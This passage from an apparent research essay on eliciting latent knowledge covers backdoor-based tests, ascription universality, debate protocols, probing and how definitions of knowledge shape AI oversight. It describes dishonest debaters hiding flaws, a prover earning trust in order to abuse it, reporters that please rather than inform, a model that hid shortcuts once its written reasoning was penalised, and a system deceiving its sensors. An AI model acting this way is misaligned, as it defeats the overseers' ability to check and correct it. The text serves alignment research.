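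The Alignment Research Center suggests testing such methods on models with backdoors. Researchers train a model to do its task normally on clean data but to output large numbers when the input contains a hidden trigger. When the model outputs a large number, a detector has to determine whether the trigger caused it. The researchers know the right answer because they planted the trigger. A less artificial test uses stories in which a character gets a factual question wrong. The language model writing the story may not know the answer, or it may be portraying a character who doesn't. A detector that could distinguish these cases would reveal something about what the model knows without being given a definition of knowledge.

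The method instead needs a definition of explanation, and in 2022 the Alignment Research Center did not have an adequate one. It was trying to formalise a kind of reasoning that is weaker than proof and can be overturned by later evidence, because nobody expects to prove from a complex predictor's weights that diamonds stay where people leave them. Even with a definition, finding the explanation for a large model's behaviour may be impossible.

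A working detector would also raise false alarms. If the owner moved the diamond to a new pedestal and pointed a new camera at it, the forecast might arise in a way that the trusted examples never covered. How often this happens depends on how broadly the owner describes the normal reason. "A camera records a diamond" covers the new pedestal, but it might also cover a camera pointed at a different diamond. The owner also couldn't tell from the alarm what had happened. Christiano and colleagues would accept that, since they only want to distinguish the expected history of an image from all the others.

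## Requiring an overseer to match every reasonable account of a model's beliefs

An overseer could try to satisfy every plausible definition of knowledge at once instead of choosing one. Christiano (2019) proposed a goal of this kind in *Towards formalizing universality*, nearly three years before the SmartVault example. An ascription is a procedure for saying what a computation believes, given how it runs. Christiano calls an overseer ascription universal if it is better informed than the computation under every reasonable ascription. He doesn't claim that there is a single correct list of what the computation believes.

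### Several sets of beliefs for one computation

The simplest way to ascribe beliefs to a computation is to ask it questions and take its answers at face value, but this would misjudge anyone who lies or doesn't speak the language. Another way is to assume the computation has a goal and infer what it must believe. If we assume a chess program is trying to win, its moves might suggest that it believes a pawn is worth a three-move head start. The same moves suggest beliefs about what people do if we assume the program is trying to play like a human.

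Like the use criterion, a third way of ascribing knowledge is based on how the output depends on the facts. Christiano's example is a program C that outputs 1 when given 113327. If 113327 had been composite, C would have output 0, so we may say that C knows the number is prime. A program that outputs 1 for every number would have output 1 even if 113327 had been composite, so we wouldn't say it knows that the number is prime.

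The supposition that 113327 was composite is a logical counterfactual, meaning that it contradicts mathematics, like the earlier supposition that 391 was prime. Suppose C works by trying every possible divisor up to 336, the largest it needs to check. For C to output 0, one of those divisions would have to leave no remainder. Dividing 113327 by 7, for example, leaves a remainder of 4, and we can't change that without changing the rest of arithmetic, including the arithmetic that C itself performs. Christiano says it isn't clear to him whether this kind of ascription can be defined precisely.

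The vagueness matters less here than it did for the use criterion, because the overseer only has to know at least as much about 113327 as C does. Anyone who can test the number for primality meets that condition, without having to decide whether C knows that it is prime.

### Humans consulting HCH

One candidate for a universal overseer is HCH ("Humans Consulting HCH"), a hypothetical arrangement in which a person, Hugh, has a machine that answers any question exactly as he would if he had the same machine. Asking it a question is in effect consulting a copy of himself, who can consult further copies. If Hugh wants to prove a theorem and sees that it would follow from three simpler results, he can give each result to a different copy. Each copy proves its result or divides it again, and the answers pass back up to Hugh.

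The arrangement only works if each copy of Hugh asks easier questions than the one he was given. If every copy passed his question on unchanged, Hugh would never get an answer. Ten levels with ten questions each would also take more than a billion copies. Nobody could do this with real people, but a model trained to imitate Hugh might approximate it.

### What it means to be better informed

We can't require the overseer to be more accurate than the computation about everything, because even learning a true fact makes some estimates worse. Someone who learns that the vault's guard is honest will think a theft less likely, which makes their estimate worse if somebody else steals the diamond that night. Christiano instead asks whose estimates a third party, the observer, would trust.

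Let E be the observer's expectations, E₁ the overseer's, and E₂ the expectations that some ascription attributes to the computation. The overseer epistemically dominates the computation, under that ascription, if for every bounded quantity X and every suitably simple piece of information Φ about the two sets of beliefs,

E[X | Φ(E₁, E₂)] = E[E₁[X] | Φ(E₁, E₂)].

The left side is the observer's estimate of X after learning Φ. The right side is the estimate the observer expects the overseer to have, also given Φ. Suppose X is 1 if someone has tampered with the SmartVault's camera and 0 if not. The observer learns that the overseer puts the chance of tampering at 10%, while an ascription to the predictor puts it at 95%. If the overseer dominates the predictor, the observer will also estimate 10%. If the observer moves towards 95%, they think the predictor has information that the overseer lacks,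 so the overseer has failed the test.

This definition handles lucky guesses well, such as those of a program that always prints "yes". The observer has no reason to trust such a program, so the overseer doesn't have to match it. But whether an overseer passes depends on the observer. If the observer has just thought of a random number, an overseer that doesn't know the number fails. Christiano regards this as a defect and hopes for a better definition based on justified belief, which he doesn't know how to define.

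No fixed overseer could dominate every computation, because there is always a more sophisticated computation. The overseer's resources therefore have to grow with the computation's, and Christiano wants the overseer to need only slightly more. He also distinguishes an ideal overseer, which reasons perfectly within its resource limits, from a practical one, which might need to inspect the computation's weights and activations for hints.

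### What an ascription may not do

A commenter asked whether a program that adds two numbers has beliefs about the rules of addition, and whether a program that converts GIF images to JPEG believes that one format is better. Christiano replied that we could say so, and could even say that the adding program has beliefs about which operations please God. The observer has no reason to think such beliefs are accurate and would never prefer them to the overseer's, so they don't make the overseer's task harder. A computation is hard to dominate only if it does work that makes its beliefs accurate.

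That reply covers unfounded beliefs, but an ascription, like a decoder, can also compute things the model does not. Suppose a program only stores a very large number, and the ascription factors it. The observer would have good reason to trust the factors, so the overseer would have to find them too. Christiano's informal rule is that a reasonable ascription must not do the "hard work". He gives examples but no precise limit on what an ascription may compute, and it is just as difficult to set such a limit for a decoder.

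Whether the rule includes derivable facts depends on how hard they are to derive. Easy ones make little difference, since an overseer with everything the program holds can derive any that an ascription includes. The difficult cases lie between these and problems like factoring a number. Christiano imagines a program that answers questions by simulating, atom by atom, a room containing Alice and Bob. Nothing in the program refers to people, but facts about Alice follow from the positions of the atoms. He assumes that some reasonable ascription would credit the program with beliefs about her. The overseer would then have to find a hypothesis that connects atoms to people, which could take a lot of work. Allowing this but not factoring may seem arbitrary, but one difference is that the translation would be useless without the simulation, whereas the factoring would work just as well on the number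 alone.

An ascription can also miss something. *Nuances with ascription universality* (Hubinger, 2019) describes a thought experiment in which a deceptive AI system is replaced with a table of all the answers it would have given. The table gives the same deceptive answers but does no reasoning, so an ascription based on finding hidden reasoning would miss the deception. Training might produce something similar when one model learns to copy a more powerful one. Christiano replied that the table is easy to dominate, and that the overseer should try to dominate the training process that produced it. This makes the standard considerably more demanding, because understanding the finished model would no longer be enough.

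### Ramanujan's insights

An overseer can't disregard a heuristic just because nobody understands it. Suppose a computation tries many simple programs on labelled photographs, keeps one that labels them well, and runs it on a new photograph. The observer expects the program to label this one correctly too, so the overseer has to match it. If the program uses rules such as "Bob's eyes are more likely to twitch when he is lying", HCH could check how well the rules explain the old data, come to trust them, and make the same deductions.

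Christiano also describes a stranger program, which forecasts the stock market by filling in a large table of numbers under certain constraints. It chooses the numbers that maximise a mathematical property of the whole table, then reads the forecast from one corner. The rows stand for unnamed properties of the world, so the other entries amount to many further beliefs. An overseer can easily confirm that the forecasts are good, but would struggle to work out what the rows mean and whether to trust the other entries. Christiano hopes that a careful reasoner would find a single interpretation of the rows that explains both the constraints and the successful forecasts, and prefer it because it is simpler than two separate explanations. He calls this discussion speculative.

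Alex Zhu's *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* (2019) gives a human example. The mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan produced nearly 3,900 results, many by flashes of insight, and others have since proved nearly all of them. A friend once gave him a puzzle about a street with houses numbered from 1 to n, where n is between 50 and 500. He had to find the house whose number has the same total to its left as to its right. (It is house 204 on a street of 288.) Ramanujan answered with a continued fraction, a nested expression that solved the whole class of such puzzles. He said he knew at once that the answer was a continued fraction, asked himself which one, and "the answer came to my mind".

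Zhu accepts that explicit reasoning can check results like these, but doubts that it could have produced them. If an AI theorem prover reasoned as Ramanujan did, HCH would have to match everything the prover had good reason to believe, including theorems nobody had yet proved.

In a reply to Zhu, Wei Dai guessed that HCH would have to reverse-engineer the prover, work out why its methods succeed, and then reason in the same way. Dai thought this plausible but worried about how much computation it would take. Christiano had assumed that HCH needs only some fixed multiple of the computation's budget. If the multiple were ten, HCH would need ten million steps for a computation of a million steps. If the requirement instead grew with the square of the number of steps, HCH would need a trillion, and Dai thought the requirement might grow faster than any fixed power. HCH might need a new theory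 of how to judge unproved mathematical claims before it could understand what the prover was doing. Ramanujan's work gives some support to this worry, since researchers were still discovering in 2011 and 2012 that passing remarks in his notebooks contained deep results. Another commenter suggested that, for some safety purposes, HCH could reject any computation it couldn't understand within its budget. That would be safer, but HCH would lose the prover's theorems.

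Christiano later answered that a universal overseer may rely on an intuition simply because it works. If the prover's intuitions keep passing checks, the overseer has reason to trust the next one. This becomes difficult when the same intuitions suggest facts that nobody can check, because a perfect record is equally consistent with intuitions that are always true and intuitions that are true only when somebody can check them. A prover that was building up trust in order to abuse it later would have the same record. The overseer therefore has to find out what else the prover knows. Christiano thinks this takes less than a full understanding of how the prover works. He gives the example of linear regression, the standard way of fitting a line to data, which probably knows nothing that its user doesn't, although running it is much easier than designing the line by hand.

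Dai replied that the second hypothesis might keep a probability of almost 50%, which would be too high for an overseer that had to rely on many such judgements. Christiano questioned the figure and said the mistake would be catastrophic only if the prover were actively working against the overseer. The disagreement about how much computation the overseer would need remained. It matters because an overseer that needs vastly more computation than the model can't supervise it in practice.

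### Flaws that nobody can find

Christiano's other main candidate for a universal overseer is debate, in which two AI systems defend different answers before a human judge. A debater supports an answer with several subclaims, the opponent disputes one of them, and they repeat this until they reach a claim simple enough for the judge to decide. The judge follows only one path through an argument that might be far too long to read in full.

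Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, describe experiments in which people debated physics problems. They wanted a method that could learn anything a model knows, so it had to favour the right answer whenever the model could efficiently find it, without needing too many human judgements. They found that a dishonest debater can often construct an argument with a fatal error that neither side can locate. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

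A dishonest debater can construct such an argument for a false claim F by picking a statement A that is about as likely to be true as false, and asserting both "A" and "if A, then F". The first assertion is wrong if A is false and the second is wrong if A is true, so an opponent who can't tell whether A is true can't say which assertion is wrong. The debater can then defend each assertion in the same way, and after twenty rounds there is one false statement among about a million. The opponent knows it is there, but an objection to any particular statement will almost certainly fail.

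RSA-2048, a 617-digit number, is another example. A fast test can prove it is composite without finding any factors. A dishonest debater who says it is prime can pick a number X and claim that RSA-2048 has no factors below X and none above it. The honest debater knows one of these claims must be wrong, but anyone who could reliably say which, round after round, could factor the number.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would cause real trouble, because the judge could learn that testing for primality is much easier than factoring. The arguments about physics were harder to dismiss. Honest arguments were also long. Two of them already contained around 30 claims each when less than half written, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim to side with the honest debater. The same problem affects attempts to approximate HCH, since a question can be split into subquestions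 that the trained copies can't answer.

Debate therefore misses some things that both debaters know. Barnes and Christiano think that human experts, too, can be justifiably 90% confident of far more than they can prove to a layperson step by step.

### Debates that need no one to find the flaw

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules so that an honest opponent doesn't have to locate the error. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, estimates the probability of each. Alice then chooses a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues from there. She gains only if she is right about the direction of his mistakes, and the human judge settles the last round.

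Alice can't profit from a flaw she can't find. Suppose one of her ten subclaims is false and neither player knows which. Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. Alice will probably choose a true one, so his estimate is off by only 0.1, and after another round of the same kind it is off by at most 0.01.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Alice can win against any Bob under two assumptions. One is provability, which requires Alice to have an argument in which she can judge every subclaim correctly. They say that an AI that can do this "in some sense" knows the answer. By that standard, a prover with Ramanujan's intuition for theorems wouldn't know a theorem until it could also answer every question in some argument that people could check.

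The other assumption is stability, which means that small doubts about the subclaims produce only small doubts about the conclusion. If the answer to each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, then for some fixed number ρ,

P(the conclusion is wrong) ≤ ρε.

For example, suppose a drug works if most studies support it, and two-thirds of them do. Reversing the majority would require overturning a quarter of the supporting studies, so ρ is 4. In a proof with 100 steps that must all be right, ρ is 100, so a 1% doubt about each step could be enough to overturn the conclusion.

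Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove that, whatever strategy a dishonest Alice uses, some Bob with a limited amount of extra computation can keep her average gains from lying close to zero. This result doesn't need stability. An honest Alice who has only a fragile argument will therefore lose, which is safe but unhelpful. Many mathematical proofs are fragile in this sense, so they suggest that debaters could give computer-checked proofs of mathematical subclaims and debate only the rest.

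The guarantee has practical limits. Bob's computation includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in each round, which is about a billion for ten subclaims. The proof constructs Bob by a procedure that needs the true answers, so nobody could run it, and training would have to find Bob some other way. The first version of the paper defined stability wrongly, which left an error in the main theorem until a revision in July 2026.

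Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, obtain stronger guarantees with simpler rules. Alice says which of her subclaims are true. She loses if Bob shows that her conclusion is too sensitive to mistakes. Otherwise, he picks a subclaim to check at random, using probabilities he can calculate from the structure of her argument. Suppose Alice says that two-thirds of the papers in a field support her, when most don't. At least a quarter of the papers she counts as support must be miscounted, so checking one at random catches her at least a quarter of the time. If she claims the support of only 50 papers out of 99, a single miscounted paper could reverse the result, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it.

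Over d rounds, Bob catches a false answer with a probability of at least 1/ρ^d. If ρ is 4 and there are five rounds, that probability is at least 1 in 1,024, so about 5,000 debates would expose the answer more than 99% of the time. If each step has 99 subclaims, checking everything would take about 9.5 billion judgements. This guarantee holds for each question, whereas the earlier one held only on average. Honesty is also each debater's best strategy, whatever the other does.

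Li and colleagues also prove that no method can do much better if it can use human judgement only by asking the judge questions. When the only available argument is fragile, checking it still takes a lot of work, even if both debaters know that its conclusion is true. They suggest that a method might get around this limit by using some knowledge of how people reach their judgements, or by exploiting the fact that a dishonest Alice also has limited computing power.

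## How each definition rules on the test cases

An overseer who can't match every reasonable account of a model's beliefs has to choose one, and would want to know which cases it gets wrong. Researchers also use four definitions not yet discussed, which count as knowledge what an overseer can check, what a limited predictor can work out, what a simple classifier can read, or what a little training can elicit.

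### Four more definitions

In 2020, Christiano proposed a definition of *accessible* information with two rules. First, information is accessible if the overseer can check it given other accessible information, even if the check is possible only once during training. The overseer can check what Alice will say, for example, but not what she is thinking. Second, if the simplest model that provides some accessible information also provides other information, that is accessible too. A model that learns to predict the next hour and the next day might also predict the next month. The full set of accessible information is found by starting with what the overseer can check and applying both rules until they add nothing new. Christiano doubts that Alice's thoughts would be accessible. A model may need to represent them in detail to predict her words, but it would need extra machinery to describe them,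 and the simplest model that predicts her words would not include that machinery.

Usable information is a response to a problem in information theory. Suppose an army intercepts encrypted messages. The standard theory says that they carry a great deal of information about the enemy's plans, because unlimited computation would decrypt them. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, instead measure how well a restricted family V of predictors can do. Let X be what a predictor sees, such as a model's activations, and let Y be what it has to predict. A predictor f gives each possible answer y a probability f(y | x). The uncertainty that remains is the average penalty of the best predictor in the family,

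H_V(Y | X) = min over f in V of E[−log₂ f(y | x)],

and the usable information is the amount by which seeing X reduces it,

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X),

where ∅ means that the predictor sees nothing.

For example, let Y be whether a plan alters the camera. If half of all plans do, a predictor with no input has a penalty of 1 bit. Suppose two activations, a and b, are each 0 or 1 at random, and a plan alters the camera exactly when they differ. A predictor that can compare them is always right, so its penalty is 0 and the usable information is 1 bit. A linear predictor, which turns a weighted sum of the activations into a probability, still has a penalty of at least 1 bit, so the usable information for the linear family is 0. If a later layer compares a with b and puts the result in a single activation, linear predictors can get the whole bit from that layer.

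Processing can increase usable information, though it can never increase information in the standard sense. Usable information also comes in degrees, unlike L-knowledge. In the same example, a predictor that gives each of its answers a probability of 95% and is right 95% of the time would extract about 0.71 bits.

A related rule is that a model knows whatever a simple probe can read from its activations. *Conditional probing* (2021) connects the two: *Conditional probing* (2021) shows that, with a standard measure of error, a probe's performance is an estimate of usable information. It also describes how to give the probe some baseline B, such as the model's input, and count only the improvement from adding the activations:

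H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, activations).

This definition counts only information that the model's own processing has made easier to extract, which would help exclude cases where the decoder does all the computation.

The probe has to be simple because a powerful one can learn the task instead of reading the answer from the network. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) tested for this by giving every word in the vocabulary a random label, which a probe could get right only by memorising it. A linear probe identified the part of speech of 97.2% of words and got 71.2% of the random labels right. A larger probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The larger probe's success is weaker evidence about the network, because it was much better at memorising but hardly any better at identifying parts of speech.

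Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue that researchers should nevertheless use the most accurate probe they can, because it gives the best estimate of the total information in the activations. But they prove that, if different sentences always produce different activations, the activations contain exactly as much information about a sentence's grammar as the sentence itself. With no limit on the probe, the network therefore counts as knowing everything that follows from its input. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers need a more formal definition of how easy information is to extract.

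The fourth definition is an elicitation standard. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), the paper on OpenAI's code-writing model Codex, counts a model as capable of a task if it does the task after suitable prompting, after fine-tuning (further training) on much less data than its original training used, or after another method that draws on abilities it already has. A model is also capable of a task if it can do another task that requires it. In one test, Codex wrote worse code after seeing examples with subtle bugs than after seeing correct examples, so it was evidently capable of better code than it sometimes wrote. By this standard, a model knows any fact it would report after such prompting or light training.

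### The verdicts

L-knowledge and usable information only make sense for questions whose answers vary. Paris is always the capital of France, so a program that always prints "yes" is right without reading anything from the model, and a predictor has no uncertainty to reduce. The verdicts below therefore treat each case as one of many similar ones, such as the capitals of many countries or the factors of many numbers. The use criterion depends on what the model has done so far, including answering the question about France.

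| Case | Explicit storage | Closure under consequence | L-knowledge | Usable information or probe | Checking plus transfer | Elicitation | Use criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored fact | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Unjoined pair | no | yes | depends on L | depends on the family of predictors | yes | depends on the length of written reasoning | no |
| Factoring | no | yes | depends on L | depends on the family of predictors | yes | depends on the length of written reasoning | no |
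| Encrypted book | no | yes | depends on L | depends on whether a predictor may contain the key | depends on whether the overseer has another copy | depends on whether a prompt may contain the key | no |
| Dominoes | no | yes | depends on L | depends on the family of predictors | yes | depends on the length of written reasoning | no |
| Chess rule | no | no | depends on L | depends on which programs we compare | yes | depends on whether training may teach the rule | depends on whether learning the rule improved play |
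| Tampered camera | depends on how much decoding counts | depends on what the predictor's information implies | depends on L | depends on the family of predictors | depends on transfer | depends on the training examples | yes |

Closure under consequence gives "yes" for the encrypted book only because the key is short. Almost certainly, only one short key turns the encrypted text into readable text. If the key were random and as long as the book, the encrypted text could decrypt to any book of that length, depending on the key, and no amount of computation could show which book was right.

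Xu and colleagues treat the usable information in an encrypted text as close to zero, which is correct if the family contains only methods for processing ordinary language. But if the family contains every fast program, it includes one with the key built in. L-knowledge also allows such a program. Elicitation raises a similar question, because the model may be able to decrypt the text if the prompt includes the key.

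### Information the model never uses

A probe can accurately read information that a model doesn't use. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Some networks were trained only on past-tense sentences, so tense could not help with the task. Probes on those networks could still tell past from present about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This was almost as accurate as probes on networks trained on a mixture of tenses.

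Much of this information seems to have come from the numbers that represented each word, which the networks had taken from earlier training on other text. When a network started with random numbers instead, probes read tense much less accurately (61% instead of 82% in one design). Hewitt and Liang's random labels would not reveal this problem, because the probe is reading information that is in the activations, even though the network has no use for it.

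A probe can miss information that a model uses, as well as find information that it doesn't use. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found both in image models that count objects. In the middle layers, replacing the activations for the objects changed the model's answer, although probes could recover little about the count there. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the objects' activations, but replacing them no longer changed the answer.

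Even a probe for truth may depend on features that don't drive the model's behaviour. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) broke such a probe down into simpler features and tested the effect of removing each from the model. The features that best matched the probe were not necessarily those the model used. Researchers can also make a probe's test stricter without intervening on the model. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026), for instance, counts an answer as encoded only if the readout is correct, reverses when the evidence supports the opposite answer, and does better than control readouts, which must stay at chance. These criteria rule out a readout that follows the wording of the question, but a pattern could meet all three without affecting the model's behaviour.

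Use can also be a matter of degree. *Represented but Ignored* (2026) examined models that take speech as input and found that probes could recover more about the speaker's tone of voice than the models' answers expressed. Pushing the activations towards one category of tone moved the answers in the same direction, so the models made at least some use of the information. The use criterion does not specify how much a model's behaviour has to depend on the tone before the model counts as knowing it.

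### A true answer behind a false one

The owner of the SmartVault needs a probe that can detect information the reporter leaves out. Mallen and Belrose (2023) tested this kind of probe in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*. They fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic errors when it contained the name Bob. In arithmetic, for example, the models accepted a result whose first digit was one too high when the name was Bob. They trained the probes only on easy questions with Alice in the prompt, then tested them on hard questions with Bob in the prompt.

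They measured how often a probe ranked a true answer above a false one, so guessing would score 0.5. The best type of probe scored 0.72 on average, compared with 0.59 for the models' own answers under Bob's name. Under Alice's name, the models scored 0.80 on hard questions. That type of probe therefore recovered about 60% of the accuracy lost under Bob's name.

This is good evidence that a simple probe can sometimes find the correct answer when a model gives an incorrect one. But the correctness of a sum is a familiar human idea, and Mallen and Belrose produced the errors with only small changes to the weights. If the SmartVault's predictor represents tampering in a way that no simple probe can read, a definition based on simple probes will miss it.

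### A rule learned from winning

Explicit storage excludes the chess rule because the rule isn't written anywhere in the program. The use criterion might include it. Suppose a program learns by playing beginners, who often lose to an early attack by the queen. Training raises a setting that rewards aggression, and the program starts to bring its queen out early. If those attacks had lost games, training would have lowered the setting. The program's play therefore depends on a fact about its opponents, and the program wins more games as a result. On a generous reading of the use criterion, the program knows that early queen attacks work against beginners.

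In Dennett's anecdote, bringing the queen out early seems to have been a weakness. If so, the program gained nothing from the rule, and the use criterion gives no reason to say that the program knew the rule.

A stricter reading would exclude the rule even if it won games. Christiano and colleagues look for a feature of the model's computation that is correlated with the relevant fact. After training, the aggression setting is the same in every game, so it can't be correlated with who the opponent is. We find a dependence only by comparing different training histories. A pattern for tampering, by contrast, can change from one plan to the next while the predictor is running.

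Closure under consequence also excludes the rule, because the rule doesn't follow from the program's information about the pieces, even if a programmer could derive it from the code.

### Teaching a fact while trying to reveal it

Light training can add a fact to a model as well as bring out one it already stores. Suppose an overseer fine-tunes a model on a hundred sentences about a company, one of which says that Anna's office will close in May. The model may then report the closure even if it had stored nothing about Anna. Limiting the amount of data doesn't prevent this, because one sentence is enough to state a fact. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* requires the method to draw on latent abilities rather than add new ones, but the overseer needed the definition in order to distinguish the two.

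*Inside-Out* dealt with this by training a linear classifier to judge answers from a model's activations, then testing it on about 1,700 questions about facts that were not in its training data, such as who wrote a particular book. It measured knowledge as the share of pairs of correct and incorrect answers in which the correct one scored higher. On average, the classifier found 40% more knowledge than the models' output probabilities did, from 14% for a Llama model to 57% for a Gemma model. For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the correct answer first even though the model had not produced it in 1,000 attempts.

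For those questions, the researchers had to add the correct answer to the list. In the factoring case, this measure, like algorithmic knowledge, may therefore count a model as knowing a factor that it can recognise but could never have found.

Keeping facts out of training works well when one fact reveals little about another, as with who wrote which book. It works less well for dominoes. An overseer could fine-tune a model on a thousand layouts with known results and test it on new ones, but the model might succeed only because the fine-tuning taught it to trace how the dominoes fall.

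We can sometimes judge whether the information came from the model by comparing how much the overseer supplied with how much came out. Mallen and Belrose generated random directions in the activations and found that a few bits were enough to pick one that scored at least 0.75. Choosing the best of 1,000 directions takes about 10 bits, the same as the answers to ten yes-or-no questions. That is far too little to supply the answers to hundreds of hard questions, so most of the information must have come from the model. This argument depends on the reader being simple, though, because a program that traces dominoes is also short but would compute the answers itself. Fine-tuning is harder to defend this way because it can change far more about the model.

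### What the overseer can check

Checking plus transfer gives "yes" for factoring because anyone can check a proposed factor with one division. By this definition, the factors are accessible even if neither the overseer nor the model can find them. The overseer can also watch the dominoes fall, play the chess program, and wait until May to see whether Anna's office closes, and none of these checks requires the model to have worked out the answer.

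Suppose two people own identical vaults with identical predictors. One can enter and inspect the camera after each trial, but the other sees only the video. Information about tampering is accessible to the first owner and may not be to the second, although the predictors' weights and activations are the same. Defining accessibility this way is reasonable for Christiano's purpose of describing what people can train a model to tell them. As a definition of what the predictor knows, it gives the wrong result, because the answer depends on whether the owner can enter the vault.

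If the owner sees only the video, the result depends on whether what the reporter learns from easy scenes transfers to this one. The training might instead produce a reporter that gives whatever answer would please the owner. Christiano worried that such a reporter might be simpler than one that translates the predictor's concepts. The truth about the tampering would then be inaccessible to the owner, however clearly the predictor represented it.

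The same problem leaves the verdict open under the elicitation definition. Mallen and Belrose's probes carried over from easy questions answered truthfully to hard ones where the model's output was wrong, which is the kind of transfer the owner needs. But the probes worked best on the middle layers, and in later layers they sometimes followed the model's false answers.

### More computation or a different kind of fact

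Many disagreements in the table are about how much computation to allow someone who reads the information in a model. With almost none, they get only what the model stores explicitly. With a little more, they can work out that Anna's office will close, and with more still, how a long row of dominoes will fall. With no limit, they get everything that follows from what the model holds, including the factors of very large numbers. Explicit storage and closure under consequence are the two ends of this scale, and L-knowledge, usable information and elicitation can fall anywhere in between.

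Two people can agree about everything inside the model and still disagree about these cases. To settle the disagreement, they would have to agree on a limit on computation, such as one forward pass, and on how to measure computation, because different measures can put the cases in a different order. For example, L-knowledge penalises long programs so heavily that the predictor may count as knowing the factors of a number at a lower limit than it counts as knowing about the tampering.

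The disagreements about tense and the chess program are about whether knowledge has to be stored, readable or used, so extra computation would not settle them. A better probe might read tense more accurately, but the network would still not use that information. More decoding of the chess program would not uncover a stored rule, even if it showed why the queen comes out early. The encrypted book also raises the question of whether someone may supply information that the model lacks, such as the key.

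No definition matches intuition on all seven cases, partly because people disagree about the unjoined pair, the dominoes and the chess rule. Most people would probably say that the model knows the stored fact and that the predictor knows about the tampering, but that a model doesn't know factors it has not found or the plot of a book it can't read. Only the use criterion gives all four answers without our first having to set a limit or fill in another detail.

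The use criterion does less well with the unjoined pair. Suppose one model could combine the two facts about Anna in a single forward pass when asked, while another would need a page of written reasoning. If we consider only what the models have done so far, neither knows that her office will close. If we instead consider how they would answer any question someone might ask, the faster model counts as knowing. But if we also allow written reasoning, the slower model counts too, and with enough reasoning, a model that has not yet traced the dominoes would count as knowing the outcome. The criterion would then also need a limit on computation.

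## What the choice of definition changes for oversight

Suppose an overseer tells a model to report everything it knows that is relevant to a plan, and penalises it for leaving anything out. The definition of knowledge determines which omissions break the rule. If the definition is too narrow, the model can act on information it isn't required to report. A definition that is too broad requires the model to give answers that would take an enormous amount of work to compute, and leaving out something it never worked out looks the same as concealing a fact.

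### Counting too little

If knowledge is defined as explicitly stored information, the owner of the SmartVault might get no warning of tampering that the forecast relied on. Training can make this problem worse. A model penalized for omissions can avoid the penalty by reporting more, or by handling the same information in a form that the overseer doesn't check. The second happened in Google's accidental training run, where a penalty on written reasoning made a model mention its shortcuts less while it took more of them. A penalty based on one kind of probe might have a similar effect on activations.

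Christiano and colleagues accept some omissions because they want answers only to questions that people already understand. In one of their examples, Alice asks Bob for a random number between 1 and 10, and he says 7 because tiny machines in his brain have influenced a neuron. The researchers would let a reporter call his answer random, since people have no better explanation of such choices. But if Alice asks for the capital of France, and a machine has replaced the part of Bob's brain that recalls facts, the reporter would be plainly wrong to say that he answers "Paris" because he learned it at school.

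This leaves room for manipulation that people have no concepts to describe. Christiano and colleagues imagine a ten-second advertisement by a brilliant marketer who wants more paperclips in the world. Five years later, a viewer decides that paperclips are wonderful and devotes their time to making them. The viewer would notice nothing wrong in hindsight, and a reporter limited to familiar questions would not warn them. Christiano and colleagues hope to catch such cases with another method, which compares the viewer with versions of the viewer who would have seen other advertisements. Almost all of those versions would think the paperclips a bad outcome. The researchers call this method a best guess that needs much more work.

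### Counting too much

If a model counts as knowing everything that follows from the information it holds, it constantly breaks the reporting rule. In a hypothetical audit, an overseer finds 1,000 facts that a model left out, of which the model had relied on 10 and had never inferred the other 990. The broad definition
 treats all 1,000 as concealed knowledge, so 99% of the accusations are unfair, and the 10 facts that matter are hard to pick out. It would be just as unfair to fault a debater for not locating an error in a long argument when the debater knows only that the error exists.

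Penalties based on a broad definition of knowledge can also teach a model to bluff. Suppose a model loses one point for a wrong answer, and one point for saying "I don't know" when it counts as knowing the answer under that definition. In those cases, a guess never loses more points than an honest "I don't know", and it loses fewer if it happens to be right.

### Whether counting too much is safe

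Demski argues that counting too much as knowledge doesn't reduce safety. The overseer is in danger only when the predictor knows something that people don't. If a broad definition covers everything the predictor really knows, a reporter that discloses everything under that definition will disclose all the dangerous facts. It may also disclose truths the predictor never worked out, but hearing them does people no harm.

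That is right about the answers, as long as someone can build the reporter and has the computing power to run it. Christiano and colleagues require a solution to run about as fast as the original model, take a similar amount of computation to train, and do the original task about as well when nobody asks it a question. They worry that systems like the SmartVault might be very effective, giving people strong incentives to use them. If the version with an honest reporter were thousands of times slower, some people would probably use the version without one.

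Suppose the predictor takes one second to forecast a plan's result, and the system considers a million plans. The search takes about 12 days. A reporter that needs another second per plan brings the total to 23 days, which the owner might accept. A reporter that spends an hour on each plan, tracing every domino and every reflection, would take 114 years.

The owner could save time by questioning the reporter only about the winning plan, but might still have to reject thousands of plans, at an hour each, before reaching one that really protects the diamond. This is because the search picks whichever plan looks best on camera, and plans that produce misleading footage look very good.

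Demski's argument therefore gives an overseer good reason to welcome extra true answers, but not to require them. Someone who judged reporters by the broad definition would also reject a reporter for not tracing the dominoes, even if it had disclosed everything the predictor used.

### Using information and ignoring it

Demski distinguishes two ways a system can fail its owner when it knows something people don't. In malign use, the system uses that knowledge to carry out a plan they would reject. For example, the SmartVault might launch itself into space with the diamond while every sensor reading stays normal. In malign negligence, a burglar tricks the sensors and takes the diamond, and the system understands what is happening but does nothing because the theft doesn't affect its reward.

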